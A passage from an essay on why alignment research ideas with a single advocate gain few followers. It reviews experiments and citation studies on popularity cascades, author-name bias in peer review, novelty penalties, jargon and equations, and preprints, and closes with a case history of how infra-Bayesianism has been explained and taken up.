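But people sampled the songs far more than researchers sample alignment theories. In the run with random order, the average song got 57 listens in each world. In the last section's example, three or four of fifty qualified researchers read an agenda carefully in five years. Luck matters more in a sample that small, so a good idea could probably disappear more easily than a good song. On the other hand, songs are a matter of taste, and a theorem or a working prototype can change minds in a way no song can. The visitors also had little at stake, and the median visitor listened to one song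 and downloaded nothing.

In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the songs' true popularity and showed the result to 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most appealing songs eventually recovered. It also cites a reanalysis of the original Music Lab data in which popularity tracked quality more closely as downloads accumulated. Presumably this happened because some people kept trying songs that others had ignored. Trying a song takes a few minutes, so correcting its reputation takes less effort than correcting that of a theory that takes weeks to learn.

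Hashemi and colleagues also reran the Music Lab design with language models instead of people. Agents built on 13 different models chose among 48 newly generated songs, reading titles and lyrics instead of listening. Seeing earlier recommendations moved the agents' choices away from their independent judgements about four times as far as it had moved people's when the list was sorted, and about nine times as far when it was unsorted. The agents were also worse at recovering from a bad start, though more capable models followed the crowd less. The comparison with people is rough, since the songs and the task were different. Still, the results are a reason not to show vote counts to AI agents that sort research for human readers.

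Researchers both choose ideas and build on them. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included both steps. Its 1,008 participants worked on small black-and-white pixel images in 128 separate chains. Each picked one of up to a dozen recent images, changed between 1 and 24 pixels, and tried to make something later participants would pick. In half of the chains, participants could see how often others had already picked each image.

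Where participants saw these counts, the images were less diverse and inequality in success was higher, at 0.69 rather than 0.61 on a scale from 0 (all images equally successful) to 1 (one image takes everything). Participants also made smaller changes and were less likely to turn an image into something fundamentally different. For the first 48 of 60 generations, separate raters found the images in these chains less aesthetic and less creative. The gap then shrank and may have reversed, but the data are too noisy to be sure. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that bold changes help while the images are poor but do more harm than good once the images are fine. If so, popularity counts do the most harm early on, which is a problem for alignment if the field is still far from a good solution.

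### One paper under two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured how an author's name affects peer review. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the same finance paper and received 534 reports. The finance paper was by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, a research associate at the same institute who had 42. Referees saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. Smith and Inoua also helped to write up the experiment.

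| Name shown | Agreed to review, of those who replied | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 30.7% | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 38.5% | 22.6% | 58.8% |

The last two columns cover the 313 referees whose invitation did not name an author, so a name could not affect who agreed to review. The name later shown on the paper affected more than their overall verdict. Referees who saw Inoua's name were less inclined than those who saw no name to agree that the information was new or that the data supported the conclusions, although both groups read the same text.

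The disadvantage of being unknown is less certain than the advantage of being famous. Referees who accepted an invitation that already named Inoua were milder, and their reports were no longer significantly harsher than those from referees who saw no author's name. Smith's advantage remained large. Forum readers are more like referees who saw the name in the invitation, because they see who wrote a post before they open it. So an unknown author on a forum may lose little compared with an anonymous one, but a good deal compared with a famous one.

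Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied the reviewing of 500 papers submitted to a conference on web search and data mining. They split the referees at random into a group that could see authors' names and a group that could not, and assigned two referees from each group to every paper. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, meaning someone with at least three earlier papers at the conference and a hundred papers overall. For example, if such a paper had a 40% chance of a favourable score without names, it would have a 52% chance with them. The multiplier was 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from four large technology companies.

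Some of this may come from which papers the referees chose to review. Referees at this conference bid for the papers they want, and those who could see authors' names bid for fewer papers and favoured those from top institutions. The experiment also ended before the committee discussed the papers and decided which to accept. Even when names were hidden, two referees of the same paper agreed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.38, so one expert's rejection is a noisy signal whoever the author is.

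Studies differ on whether an author's country affects how their work is judged. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts while varying the authors' country and university, and found only weak evidence that either mattered. The British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial* reports on a randomised trial at the journal *Functional Ecology*, in which referees who knew the authors' identities favoured papers from richer countries and from countries where people speak better English. A reanalysis of the same trial, *Editors Are Biased Too* (2024), found that editors also favoured some authors over others whose papers had scored equally well. These studies looked at where an author worked, but a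 one-advocate idea depends much more on who the author is. The evidence on that is mostly Smith's paper and the 81 conference papers with a famous author.

Conference papers resemble conceptual alignment research more than songs do, since specialists read both for technical merit. But a referee has to finish the paper and write a report, while a forum reader can stop at any point. Forum readers may also have followed the advocate's posts for years and formed firm opinions about them. Inoua was unknown to his referees, and none of these experiments tested an author whom referees already thought was wrong, so the experiments don't show how much a bad reputation hurts an idea's reception.

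### Reputation as evidence

Referees' trust in a famous author can be reasonable, because people with good records tend to write good papers. The experiment with Smith's paper can't show whether the 23% rejection rate under his name or the 48% rate without a name was closer to what the paper deserved. But if ten people like a post because they respect its author, an outside observer would be wrong to count them as ten independent opinions.

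Authors seem to know that a prestigious name helps a submission. In a study of 57 physics journals, summarised by the research digest The Living Library, more prestigious first authors were less likely to anonymise their submissions when the publisher encouraged but didn't require it.

When no one else takes up an idea, that is stronger evidence against it if its advocate has thousands of regular readers than if the advocate is a newcomer. In the last section's example, each of fifty researchers had a 10% chance of examining an idea, and if none of them took it up, the chance that it was good fell to 2.7%. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, researchers were about a third more likely to agree to review the paper under Smith's name than under Inoua's. If a famous advocate raises the 10% by the same proportion, to 13.5%, the chance that the idea is good falls to 1.7%.

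A follower is also weaker evidence that an idea is good when the advocate is famous. In the original example, an examiner had a 30% chance of taking up a good idea and a 3% chance of taking up a bad one, so one follower multiplied the odds that the idea was good by ten. Suppose that respect for the advocate raises those chances to 40% and 10% (both invented figures). One follower then multiplies the odds by only four, and it would take two such followers, judging independently, to provide stronger evidence than one who had never heard of the advocate.

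### Novel proposals and strict experts

Hiding the author's name doesn't make people neutral about the idea. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied a competition for research proposals on hormone-related diseases at an American medical school. It attracted 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The organisers removed the names and recruited 142 medical researchers, only some of whom worked on these diseases, to score 15 randomly assigned proposals each from 1 to 10.

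A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured novelty as the fraction of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. In their statistical model, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points (about one standard deviation) lower than the least novel one, after adjusting for the topic, the author's record and features such as length. The most novel fifth of the proposals accounted for most of the penalty. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score.

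Researchers can't assign novelty at random, so this result is less secure than the others. It relies on 689 of the 2,130 scores, for proposals from inside the university, where the researchers had enough information about the authors. They also concede that very novel proposals may simply be worse on average. Nobody knows how good the proposals were, and most never became research projects that could have shown it.

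The evidence on expertise is stronger, because evaluators received proposals at random. Evaluators whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that experts were marking down their rivals and found none. They think specialists notice more problems. Rankings based on the closest experts differed from rankings based on everyone's average by about 32 places out of 150.

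A theorist from a neighbouring agenda who gives a one-advocate idea 4 out of 10 might give most ideas in the area a 4 or a 5. Asking the theorist to rank several ideas would correct for this general harshness while still using their expertise. Praise from someone in a distant field should be adjusted downward, since that person may have missed the problems.

People have to judge grant proposals, like alignment agendas, before there are results. But these were six-page proposals in a field with a shared vocabulary, and the novelty measure only picked up new combinations of familiar keywords. A theory with its own notation is much further from what its readers know, perhaps so far that they wouldn't score it at all. Scoring a proposal also takes far less effort than spending two years on it, so a researcher might rate an idea highly and still not work on it.

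Evaluators disagreed no more about the novel proposals than about the others. They marked the novel ones down by similar amounts, so if the low scores were a mistake, it was a shared mistake that averaging more scores would not remove. A funder who suspects that evaluators have marked down an unusual alignment idea unfairly would probably learn more by paying one evaluator to study it for a month than by asking twenty more for a quick score.

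## Publication records: notation, venue and late recognition

None of these experiments varied an idea's notation or venue. Researchers have studied those barriers mostly through publication records, checking across many papers whether those with more of some feature, such as equations, get fewer citations. Citations by unrelated authors are a rough measure of uptake. But authors choose how they write and where they publish, so a paper full of equations may also differ from others in subject, audience and quality.

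### Equations and jargon

Most biologists do empirical work, but they need theory to tell them what to test. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, examined all 649 papers that three leading journals in ecology and evolution published in 1998. They counted the equations per page and each paper's citations up to May 2011, excluding self-citations. Only 247 papers had any equations, and the average was 0.43 per page, so one more equation per page is a big difference.

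They also wanted to know who was put off by equations, so they classed a citing paper as theoretical if a word such as "model" appeared in its title or abstract. This rule was correct for 84.5% of the 200 papers they checked by hand. The table gives the change in citations associated with each additional equation per page, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Citations from | Equation in the main text | Equation in an appendix |
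|---|---|---|
| All papers | −28% (−43% to −8%) | −1% (−35% to +52%) |
| Non-theoretical papers | −35% (−50% to −16%) | +7% (−32% to +70%) |
| Theoretical papers | −4% (−27% to +26%) | −2% (−40% to +61%) |

The equations in these papers seem to have put off non-theoretical readers but few theorists. Long papers with many equations did somewhat better among theorists. Fawcett and Higginson found no penalty for equations in an appendix and suggest moving them there, but the intervals in the last column are wide enough to include a loss of a third.

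If alignment research works the same way, a difficult theory mainly loses experimenters, and perhaps funders, but keeps the people who could extend the mathematics, which would be a fairly mild barrier. However, most theoretical biologists could probably read the equations in these papers. Private notation is unfamiliar to theorists too, so their reaction may be closer to the −35% than to the −4%.

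The journal published several critical letters in reply. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, reran the analysis and let the effect of equations differ between journals. In *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory than the others, each extra equation per page in the main text was associated with about twice as many citations. The size of this effect is probably uncertain, since only 121 of the papers came from that journal. But Gibbons's model fitted the data better than the original, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

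Gibbons also suggested that the original result may arise because biologists are less interested in theory than in experiments. This could be rational, since most proposed theories are likely to be wrong. Papers with many equations are usually theoretical, and citation counts can't show whether readers disliked the equations or expected little from the theory. Advocates of a neglected alignment theory and their critics disagree about which of these explains the neglect.

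In another letter, *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, Fernandes (2012) argued that without equations, the same papers might have been unintelligible even to experts and cited just as little. He added that citations don't measure understanding. He pointed out that the paper on BLAST, a tool for comparing genetic sequences, had 32,000 citations although users commonly misread the tool's main statistic.

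In *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, Chitnis and Smith (2012) cited their own model of malaria immunity, which they had described entirely in analogies. They could not turn it into a formal description afterwards, which they said made it almost useless as a basis for further work. An advocate who drops the notation to attract readers could likewise end up with more people who like the idea but nobody who can build on it.

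Unfamiliar words may put readers off as equations do. In *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) studied 21,486 papers about caves, which geologists, zoologists and anthropologists study using different vocabularies. They collected about 1,500 specialised terms from glossaries and reviews and measured the fraction of each title and abstract made up of these terms. Papers with more jargon had fewer citations. Kornei (2021) reports in *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* that none of the papers with over 450 citations had any jargon in the title.

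The breadth of the subject is an obvious confounder, because a paper on one kind of rock in one cave has to name the rock and would interest few people under any title. The finding about the most cited papers is even weaker evidence, because very few papers get 450 citations and many neglected papers presumably have plain titles.

Noichl (2021), in *Jargon for Trouble*, ran a similar test on philosophy papers published since 2000, using a different measure of jargon. After ten years, papers with simpler titles had about 0.92 more citations, when the average paper had 6.45. That difference of about 14% is noticeable but far too small to explain why a theory has no followers if it would otherwise have had twenty.

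Some jargon is hard to recognise because it consists of ordinary words, such as "shard" and "tiling" in the alignment agendas with those names. In *Words as Gatekeepers* (2022), Lucy and colleagues analysed 12 million abstracts and counted both rare terms and common words that a field uses in its own sense. The relationship between jargon and total citations varied by field, but papers with more jargon nearly always had less influence outside their own field. Lucy and colleagues don't claim that the jargon was the cause.

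Other studies found no penalty, or even an advantage. Kornei describes a study by David Markowitz of nearly 20,000 proposals to the US National Science Foundation. Proposals with fewer common words in their abstracts tended to win more money. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* tested standard advice on writing abstracts against citation counts in each discipline. About half of the recommendations, including those to be brief and clear, were associated with fewer citations. Technical language may reassure specialists that an author is competent, so unusual terminology probably does the most harm when an idea needs readers from another field, as when machine-learning researchers would have to use a mathematical theory of alignment.

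### Forum posts and arXiv

There is more data on venue, but less of it is relevant. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) looks at papers accepted by leading computer-science conferences and also posted on arXiv by their authors. It compares those posted before the conference announced its decision with those posted afterwards. The papers posted earlier had 65% more citations in the following year, after adjusting for the conference, the authors' earlier citation records and time on arXiv.

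Feldman and colleagues say this finding is not causal. Authors probably post early when they are proud of a paper, or when the topic is moving fast and they fear someone else will publish first. Papers of both kinds would attract citations anyway, and an author's earlier record is weak evidence of how good this particular paper is.

A much larger comparison, *Is preprint the future of science?* (2021), covers 69.4 million papers from 1991 to 2020 in all disciplines. Papers with preprints had about twice as many citations as papers without, and they had more in every field examined. Preprints also made the work public 14 months earlier on average. Some of the citation gap must come from differences between authors who post preprints and those who don't, since the 65% figure came from a comparison that controlled for more of those differences.

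Neither comparison includes anything like a forum-only writeup. Every paper in the study by Feldman and colleagues passed peer review at a leading conference and ended up on arXiv. A forum post is public immediately, so putting the work on arXiv too would mainly help academics find and cite it. The studies don't measure that effect separately.

Even a real increase of 65% would help an obscure idea only a little. In the earlier example, each of fifty qualified researchers had only a 2% chance of examining a good idea, and the idea had a 26% chance of gaining at least one follower. If an arXiv version raised the 2% to 3.3%, the 26% would rise to 39%, and the idea would probably still have no followers.

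In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues used software to group 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers by subject. Theoretical work was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. A few authors dominated the forum posts on the foundations of alignment. An academic who searched only arXiv in 2022 would therefore have thought alignment was more applied than it was, and would have missed much of the work most likely to have a single advocate.

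The division also makes the effect of venue hard to measure. If academics cite forum posts less than arXiv papers, they may be overlooking the forum, or they may not care for the mostly theoretical work posted there. Kirchner and colleagues didn't count citations, so their data can't show how large the difference is or which explanation is right.

Citation databases can also miss researchers building on each other's forum posts. The LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research* mentions a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. When one researcher there builds on another's post, the record is usually a link or a comment thread, which scholarly databases seldom count. An idea with several followers on the forum could therefore look abandoned to someone relying on those databases.

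Also in 2022, the LessWrong post *Your posts should be on arXiv* urged alignment researchers to put their forum work on arXiv, where academics could find and cite it more easily. This takes little work once a post is finished, so the advice is probably good even if the gain is well below 65%. It helps least when the idea is hard to read, since a researcher who gives up on the forum post will also give up on the same text on arXiv.

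### Papers recognised late

Some papers go almost unnoticed for decades and then become important. The bibliometrician Anthony van Raan called them Sleeping Beauties. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Ke and colleagues measured the delay in 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they divided the shortfall below the line by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), then added up the results.

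A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the eleventh scores 90, while a paper whose annual citations rise by two each year scores 0. Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between Sleeping Beauties and other papers, and concluded that late recognition is not exceptional. The recognition often came from another discipline. This fits the jargon studies, and suggests that the right audience for an ignored alignment theory could be, for example, economists or control engineers.

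A paper that is never cited also scores 0, because its citations never rise to a peak. The method finds neglected papers only if they later succeed, so it can't show what share of neglected papers are good.

A list of Sleeping Beauties, papers recognized long after publication, doesn't show how many good papers are still ignored. If later readers rescue ten of 10,000 ignored papers, perhaps only 20 were good and readers found half of them, or perhaps 2,000 were good and readers found one in two hundred. Neglect is a reliable sign that a paper is bad in the first case, but in the second, readers have missed 1,990 good papers. Famous examples of ignored geniuses have the same limitation, and so does the story of the scaling-laws paper from the comments on Wentworth's post.

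These studies can show how the chance of late recognition changes with time. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, summarises his earlier finding that for papers with hardly any citations, this chance falls steeply as the years pass. For papers that a few people kept citing, the length of the wait mattered less. The steep fall may occur because good ignored papers tend to be recognised early, leaving mostly bad ones, or because people stop looking at old papers. In either case, an advocate shouldn't count on being recognised eventually, and one or two people who keep an idea in circulation may help it more than their number suggests.

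Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, avoided selecting on success by classifying papers by their reference lists, which were fixed at publication, and then following novel and ordinary papers alike. They took research articles from 2001 across all disciplines and called an article novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, giving more weight to journals that were far apart.

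Highly novel articles were more likely than others to end up among the 1% most cited, but they took longer to get there. They appeared in less prestigious journals, their citation counts varied more, and their extra recognition came from other fields. This pattern is better evidence for the neglect of good ideas than any list of Sleeping Beauties. Medical evaluators similarly gave lower scores to the most novel proposals.

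This evidence still doesn't show that a typical novel idea is good. Even if novelty doubled an article's chance of reaching the top 1%, 98% of novel articles would not reach it. Every article in the sample had been accepted by a journal, whereas most forum posts were never submitted to one. The measure depends on reference lists, so it would miss a theory that is new because of its mathematics, especially if its author cites little besides their own posts.

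### After an eminent scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin asked whether leading scientists keep others out of their fields. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and the small subfields each had been working in. Because a subfield may be growing or shrinking anyway, they matched these subfields with similar ones in which a comparable eminent scientist was still alive, and measured how the two groups diverged after the death.

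A scientist's early death has little to do with their subfield's prospects, so the loss of the scientist probably caused the difference. This makes the result more trustworthy than the comparisons of notation and venue, since authors choose both themselves.

After a leading scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield, while other researchers published more, by about 8% on average. Many of them were new to the subfield. They drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive.

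This supports the view that good ideas go undeveloped because of who dominates a field. If it applies to alignment, the neglected ideas are alternatives to those of the best-known researchers, which could include an idea whose only advocate is obscure. It gives less support to a famous advocate whose theory has no followers, because the newcomers brought other ideas rather than continuing the dead scientist's programme. That programme shrank when its collaborators published less.

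A lone advocate might also deter others from working on the advocate's idea, as the eminent biologists did in their subfields. A newcomer to a theory that one person has developed for years may expect that person to correct every variation. But the biologists' subfields were attractive enough that outsiders moved in once they could. The study can't show whether anyone wants to enter the field of a theorist with two collaborators.

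### What a study of alignment ideas would need

To separate the effect of barriers from the effect of quality, researchers would need a list of ideas chosen regardless of what happened to them later. It could include every proposal for a new alignment method that appeared on the two forums in a given year, even the forgotten ones. Paid specialists would then read each proposal in full and judge it without knowing how many followers it had. Hiding the author would be harder, because private notation identifies an author about as well as a name does.

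The researchers would also have to change the notation and venue themselves, because authors who volunteer to rewrite their work differ from those who don't. They could randomly choose which proposals to rewrite in standard notation and, separately, which to post on arXiv. If the rewrites attracted followers mainly to proposals that the specialists had rated highly, that would suggest that the notation had been hiding good ideas. If just as many followers came to the poor proposals, the rewrites would only have publicized proposals regardless of quality.

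To measure the outcome, the researchers would need to look for links between posts as well as citations, and to ask likely readers whether they had tried an idea and given it up.

The main obstacle to a trial is the number of ideas it would need. If rewriting raised the share of ideas that find a follower from 10% to 20%, a trial would need about 200 ideas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2025 survey lists only about 70 agendas across the field. There are enough individual forum posts, but rewriting 200 of them at a week each would take one person about four years.

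## Infra-Bayesianism: a hard-to-read theory and the attempts to explain it

Nobody has run a trial like that, but the history of infra-Bayesianism is a rough substitute, though it covers only one theory. Since 2020 people have explained the theory at least ten times, in posts, interviews, videos and papers, and LessWrong's records show what others wrote about it after each attempt.

### What the theory does

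In standard Bayesian learning theory, an agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of how the world might behave, and gives each one a probability. Proofs that the agent will learn to act well usually assume that the true description is on the list. Brittany Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* why it won't be. The real world contains the agent, and no agent can hold a complete model of something more complex than itself. Learning theorists call a setting non-realizable when the true description is not on the list.

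Gelb gives the example of an agent that watches coin flips and assumes the coin has some fixed bias. But the flips come as one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about two-thirds to the side that is about to stop coming up. More data doesn't help, because none of the agent's hypotheses describes the pattern.

Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to be incomplete, for example by specifying that touching a hot stove always burns while leaving the weather open. Formally, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the partial description, and the agent has no opinion about which is likelier. The agent ranks each option by its worst expected result across the set. Kosoy and Appel personify the worst case as an adversary called Murphy, who can do anything the hypothesis allows.

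Gelb illustrates this with a bet. Omega, an excellent predictor, has two unrelated yes-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and asks Bob one of them. Bob can decline to bet, or bet on an answer and win $1.10 if he is right and lose $1 if he is wrong. As a Bayesian, he thinks he has a 50% chance of being right, so he values the bet at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, or 5 cents. But Omega predicts his answers to both questions and asks one he will get wrong if there is one. Bob wins only if he would get both right, which happens a quarter of the time, so the bet is worth 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, or −47.5 cents.

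Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, assumes nothing about how Omega picks the question. Her set of distributions includes the one that makes Bob lose, so her worst case is −47.5 cents if she bets and zero if she declines. She therefore declines. If Omega were picking at random, the bet would be worth 5 cents, but Ingrid would still decline it unless she had learned that the choice was random.

The harder problem is how to learn from observations without abandoning a good plan. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), which Alexander Appel (under the name Diffractor) wrote up with Kosoy, gives an example in which an agent sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In the world called COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for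 saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which world it is in.

Always saying "tails" is the plan with the best worst case, earning 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Naming the correct side each time earns 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, either answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so the choice looks like a tie and the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. Appel and Kosoy solve this by having the agent remember how much it expected to earn in each world from the case where the coin lands tails. Adding those amounts (0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS) makes "tails" the better answer again. Storing them requires more complicated objects than probability distributions, and much of the theory's unfamiliar notation describes those objects.

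### Where readers stopped

Appel warned in the introduction that the posts were like a mathematics textbook, with each concept building on the last, and offered a group read-through on a chat server. LessWrong estimates that the August 2020 posts take almost four hours to read, with more than half of that time spent on proofs, which can't be followed at normal reading speed.

The points and comments on LessWrong's posts tagged *Infra-Bayesianism* suggest how far people got. In May 2026, the introduction had 111 points and 62 comments. The next post, which sets out the basic mathematics, had 41 points and 20 comments, and the one after that had 22 and 7. Each of the five posts of proofs had 8 points and no comments. Some people may have read the proofs without commenting, but if many had worked through them, somebody would probably have asked a question.

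In LessWrong's annual review, one member called the sequence their favourite agent-foundations work of 2020, adding that they said so "without actually understanding it". They liked its aim of replacing probabilities for everything with simple partial rules. That's a reasonable thing to like, but a vote cast for that reason isn't evidence of whether the mathematics achieves the aim.

In March 2022 Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, advertised for someone to explain the theory. *Job Offering* (2022) says that several people had "bounced off" the existing posts and that he was tempted to call the experience nearly universal. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but still couldn't confidently use the concepts in his own research. A commenter with a background in mathematics had also given up, saying it wasn't clear the theory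 was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. Another thought the posts described an established subject, and realised the work was original only after searching for lectures and finding none.

David Matolcsi, who studied the theory with Kosoy as his mentor, wrote in February 2023 that by her count only three people fully understood the 2020 sequence. Two of the three were presumably Kosoy and Appel.

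A note at the top of the introduction now advises newcomers to start elsewhere, because the sequence uses "obsolete notation" and was not designed for teaching. The few readers who learned that notation therefore know one that the theory no longer uses. Appel had already written, in a review of the post, that he could explain much of the material better from scratch. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy advises writers to assume that the typical reader is a skimmer, and to keep a term out of a theorem's statement if its definition is hidden elsewhere in the text. The 2020 posts would have had more readers if they had followed this advice.

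### The explanations and what came after them

A reader, Adam Shimi, wrote the first distillation, *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021). Daniel Filan then interviewed Kosoy on his AI safety podcast, AXRP, in 2021 and 2022. Jan Kirchner and Thomas Larsen each posted a distillation in May 2022, and a video series for beginners followed in September. Gelb's introduction appeared in parts during 2025. The table gives the points and comments listed on LessWrong.

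| Date | Post | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | The original introduction | 111 | 62 |
| January 2021 | Shimi's distillation | 61 | 0 |
| March 2021 | First AXRP interview | 35 | 12 |
| March 2022 | Demski's job advertisement | 130 | 22 |
| April 2022 | Second AXRP interview | 25 | 10 |
| May 2022 | Kirchner's distillation | 41 | 3 |
| May 2022 | Larsen's distillation | 42 | 9 |
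| September 2022 | Video series | 140 | 6 |
| May 2025 | Gelb's introduction, first part | 57 | 3 |
| December 2025 | Gelb's introduction, latest part | 16 | 2 |

The advertisement and the video series both have more points than the original introduction. LessWrong members evidently wanted to understand the theory, or at least to have someone explain it clearly.

There is little sign that the early explanations led anyone to work on the theory. The list has no technical posts on it by anyone except Kosoy and Appel in the fourteen months after Shimi's post. The interviews may have helped people in ways the list doesn't record. In a comment on Demski's advertisement, one reader said the first AXRP episode was probably the first thing about infra-Bayesianism they hadn't bounced off.

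Activity rose after the advertisement. According to a one-word reply in its comments, it led to a hire who later produced something. By the end of September 2022 the list had gained the two distillations, the videos, a set of exercises and a proposal to test one of the theory's definitions. But in April 2022 there was also a popular LessWrong post calling for more distillation of alignment research in general, and an advertisement from Kosoy for a mathematician. Either of these, or the first advertisement, could have caused the increase. Almost everything outsiders wrote that year explained the theory rather than extending it.

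People who extended the theory tended to come to it through mentoring. A researcher who posts as Yegreg wrote about quantum logic during a research sprint at MATS, the programme where Matolcsi also studied the theory. A year later, Yegreg published a long post interpreting quantum mechanics in Kosoy's terms. This is the closest thing to uptake on the list. Matolcsi noticed that he and others with pure mathematics degrees had chosen infra-Bayesianism because it was the most mathematical alignment proposal available, and he came to think this was a bad way to choose. People who adopt the theory for that reason are weaker evidence of its merit than people who compared it with the alternatives.

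Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, doesn't count as uptake, because MIRI first commissioned it and she continued it at CORAL, Kosoy's research group. It is much easier to read than the original. One reader called the first part the best explanation of the subject they had seen, and Kosoy answered a technical objection in the comments. But the second part has to cover ordinary reinforcement learning theory, the study of agents that learn from rewards, because the third part generalises that theory. A clearer text can spare readers the theory's private notation, but they still have to learn the prerequisites.

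Kosoy and Appel have also begun to write for academics. In 2024 Kosoy posted a paper on arXiv about bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In April 2025 the two announced *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* on LessWrong, but gave the paper a plainer title, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). Regret is the gap between how well an agent does and how well the best policy would have done. The paper adapts a tool that learning theorists already use, the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures roughly how much an agent can lose in worlds that its observations barely distinguish from the one it expects. Learning theorists can now read part of the theory in familiar terms without knowing that it came from alignment research.

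*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) is about the performance of agents built on the theory rather than proofs. An agent designed to maximise its worst case should win on worst-case robustness, so the main result is weak evidence that the theory is useful more widely. The paper is evidence that others are taking up the theory only if its authors came to it from outside Kosoy's group.

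The staff is still only about three full-time equivalents, on the survey's estimate for 2025. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, supported Kosoy's earlier work, according to the announcement of a discussion event, *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The 2024 survey found $123,000 in public funding for 2023 and 2024, or about $20,000 per researcher per year, so other money presumably paid for much of the work. After six years, Kosoy herself is still the theory's main source of new researchers. She asked for expressions of interest in a mentorship programme in February 2025, and in January 2026 she was recruiting through PIBBSS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research.

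### The verdict of a reader who spent three months on it

Matolcsi, a mathematician by training, spent about three months at MATS studying infra-Bayesianism and is the best-documented example of someone who learned the theory but didn't continue working on it. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi (2023) examines whether the theory solves the problem it was built for, which is how an agent can act well in a world missing from its hypotheses.

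He starts with a weakness of ordinary learning theory. Suppose an agent assumes that each observation depends only on its latest action and chance. It could adopt the silly policy of taking the worse of two actions as long as the observations alternate perfectly, then switching permanently to the better one when the pattern breaks. Under the agent's hypotheses, a long perfect alternation almost never happens, so the policy has low regret and the usual guarantees permit it. If the observations do keep alternating, the agent takes the worse action forever.

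An infra-Bayesian agent with equally narrow hypotheses can have the same flaw. Its guarantee protects it only against tricks that Murphy has reason to use. In Matolcsi's example, a Murphy with enough control to produce a perfect alternation would do more damage by sending the bad observation every time, so the agent doesn't need to prepare for alternation.

The theory does better on a more complicated pattern. Suppose a bad observation arrives at every position whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1. About 61% of positions are square-free. A machine with finitely many states can't produce this pattern, so a classical agent that considers only such machines has no hypothesis for it and may respond foolishly. An infra-Bayesian agent can have the partial hypothesis that positions divisible by 4 or 9 always bring a good observation. Under this hypothesis,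 Murphy could send bad observations at all the other positions, which are about 67% of the total. If the square-free pattern would make the agent choose the worse action every time, Murphy could follow that pattern instead. It would give up bad observations at only about 6% of positions, and would usually gain more than that from the agent's mistakes. A policy that can be fooled this way therefore has high regret, and the guarantee rules it out. Matolcsi regards this as a real improvement, and hopes that a manageable set of partial hypotheses could cover most worlds in the same way.

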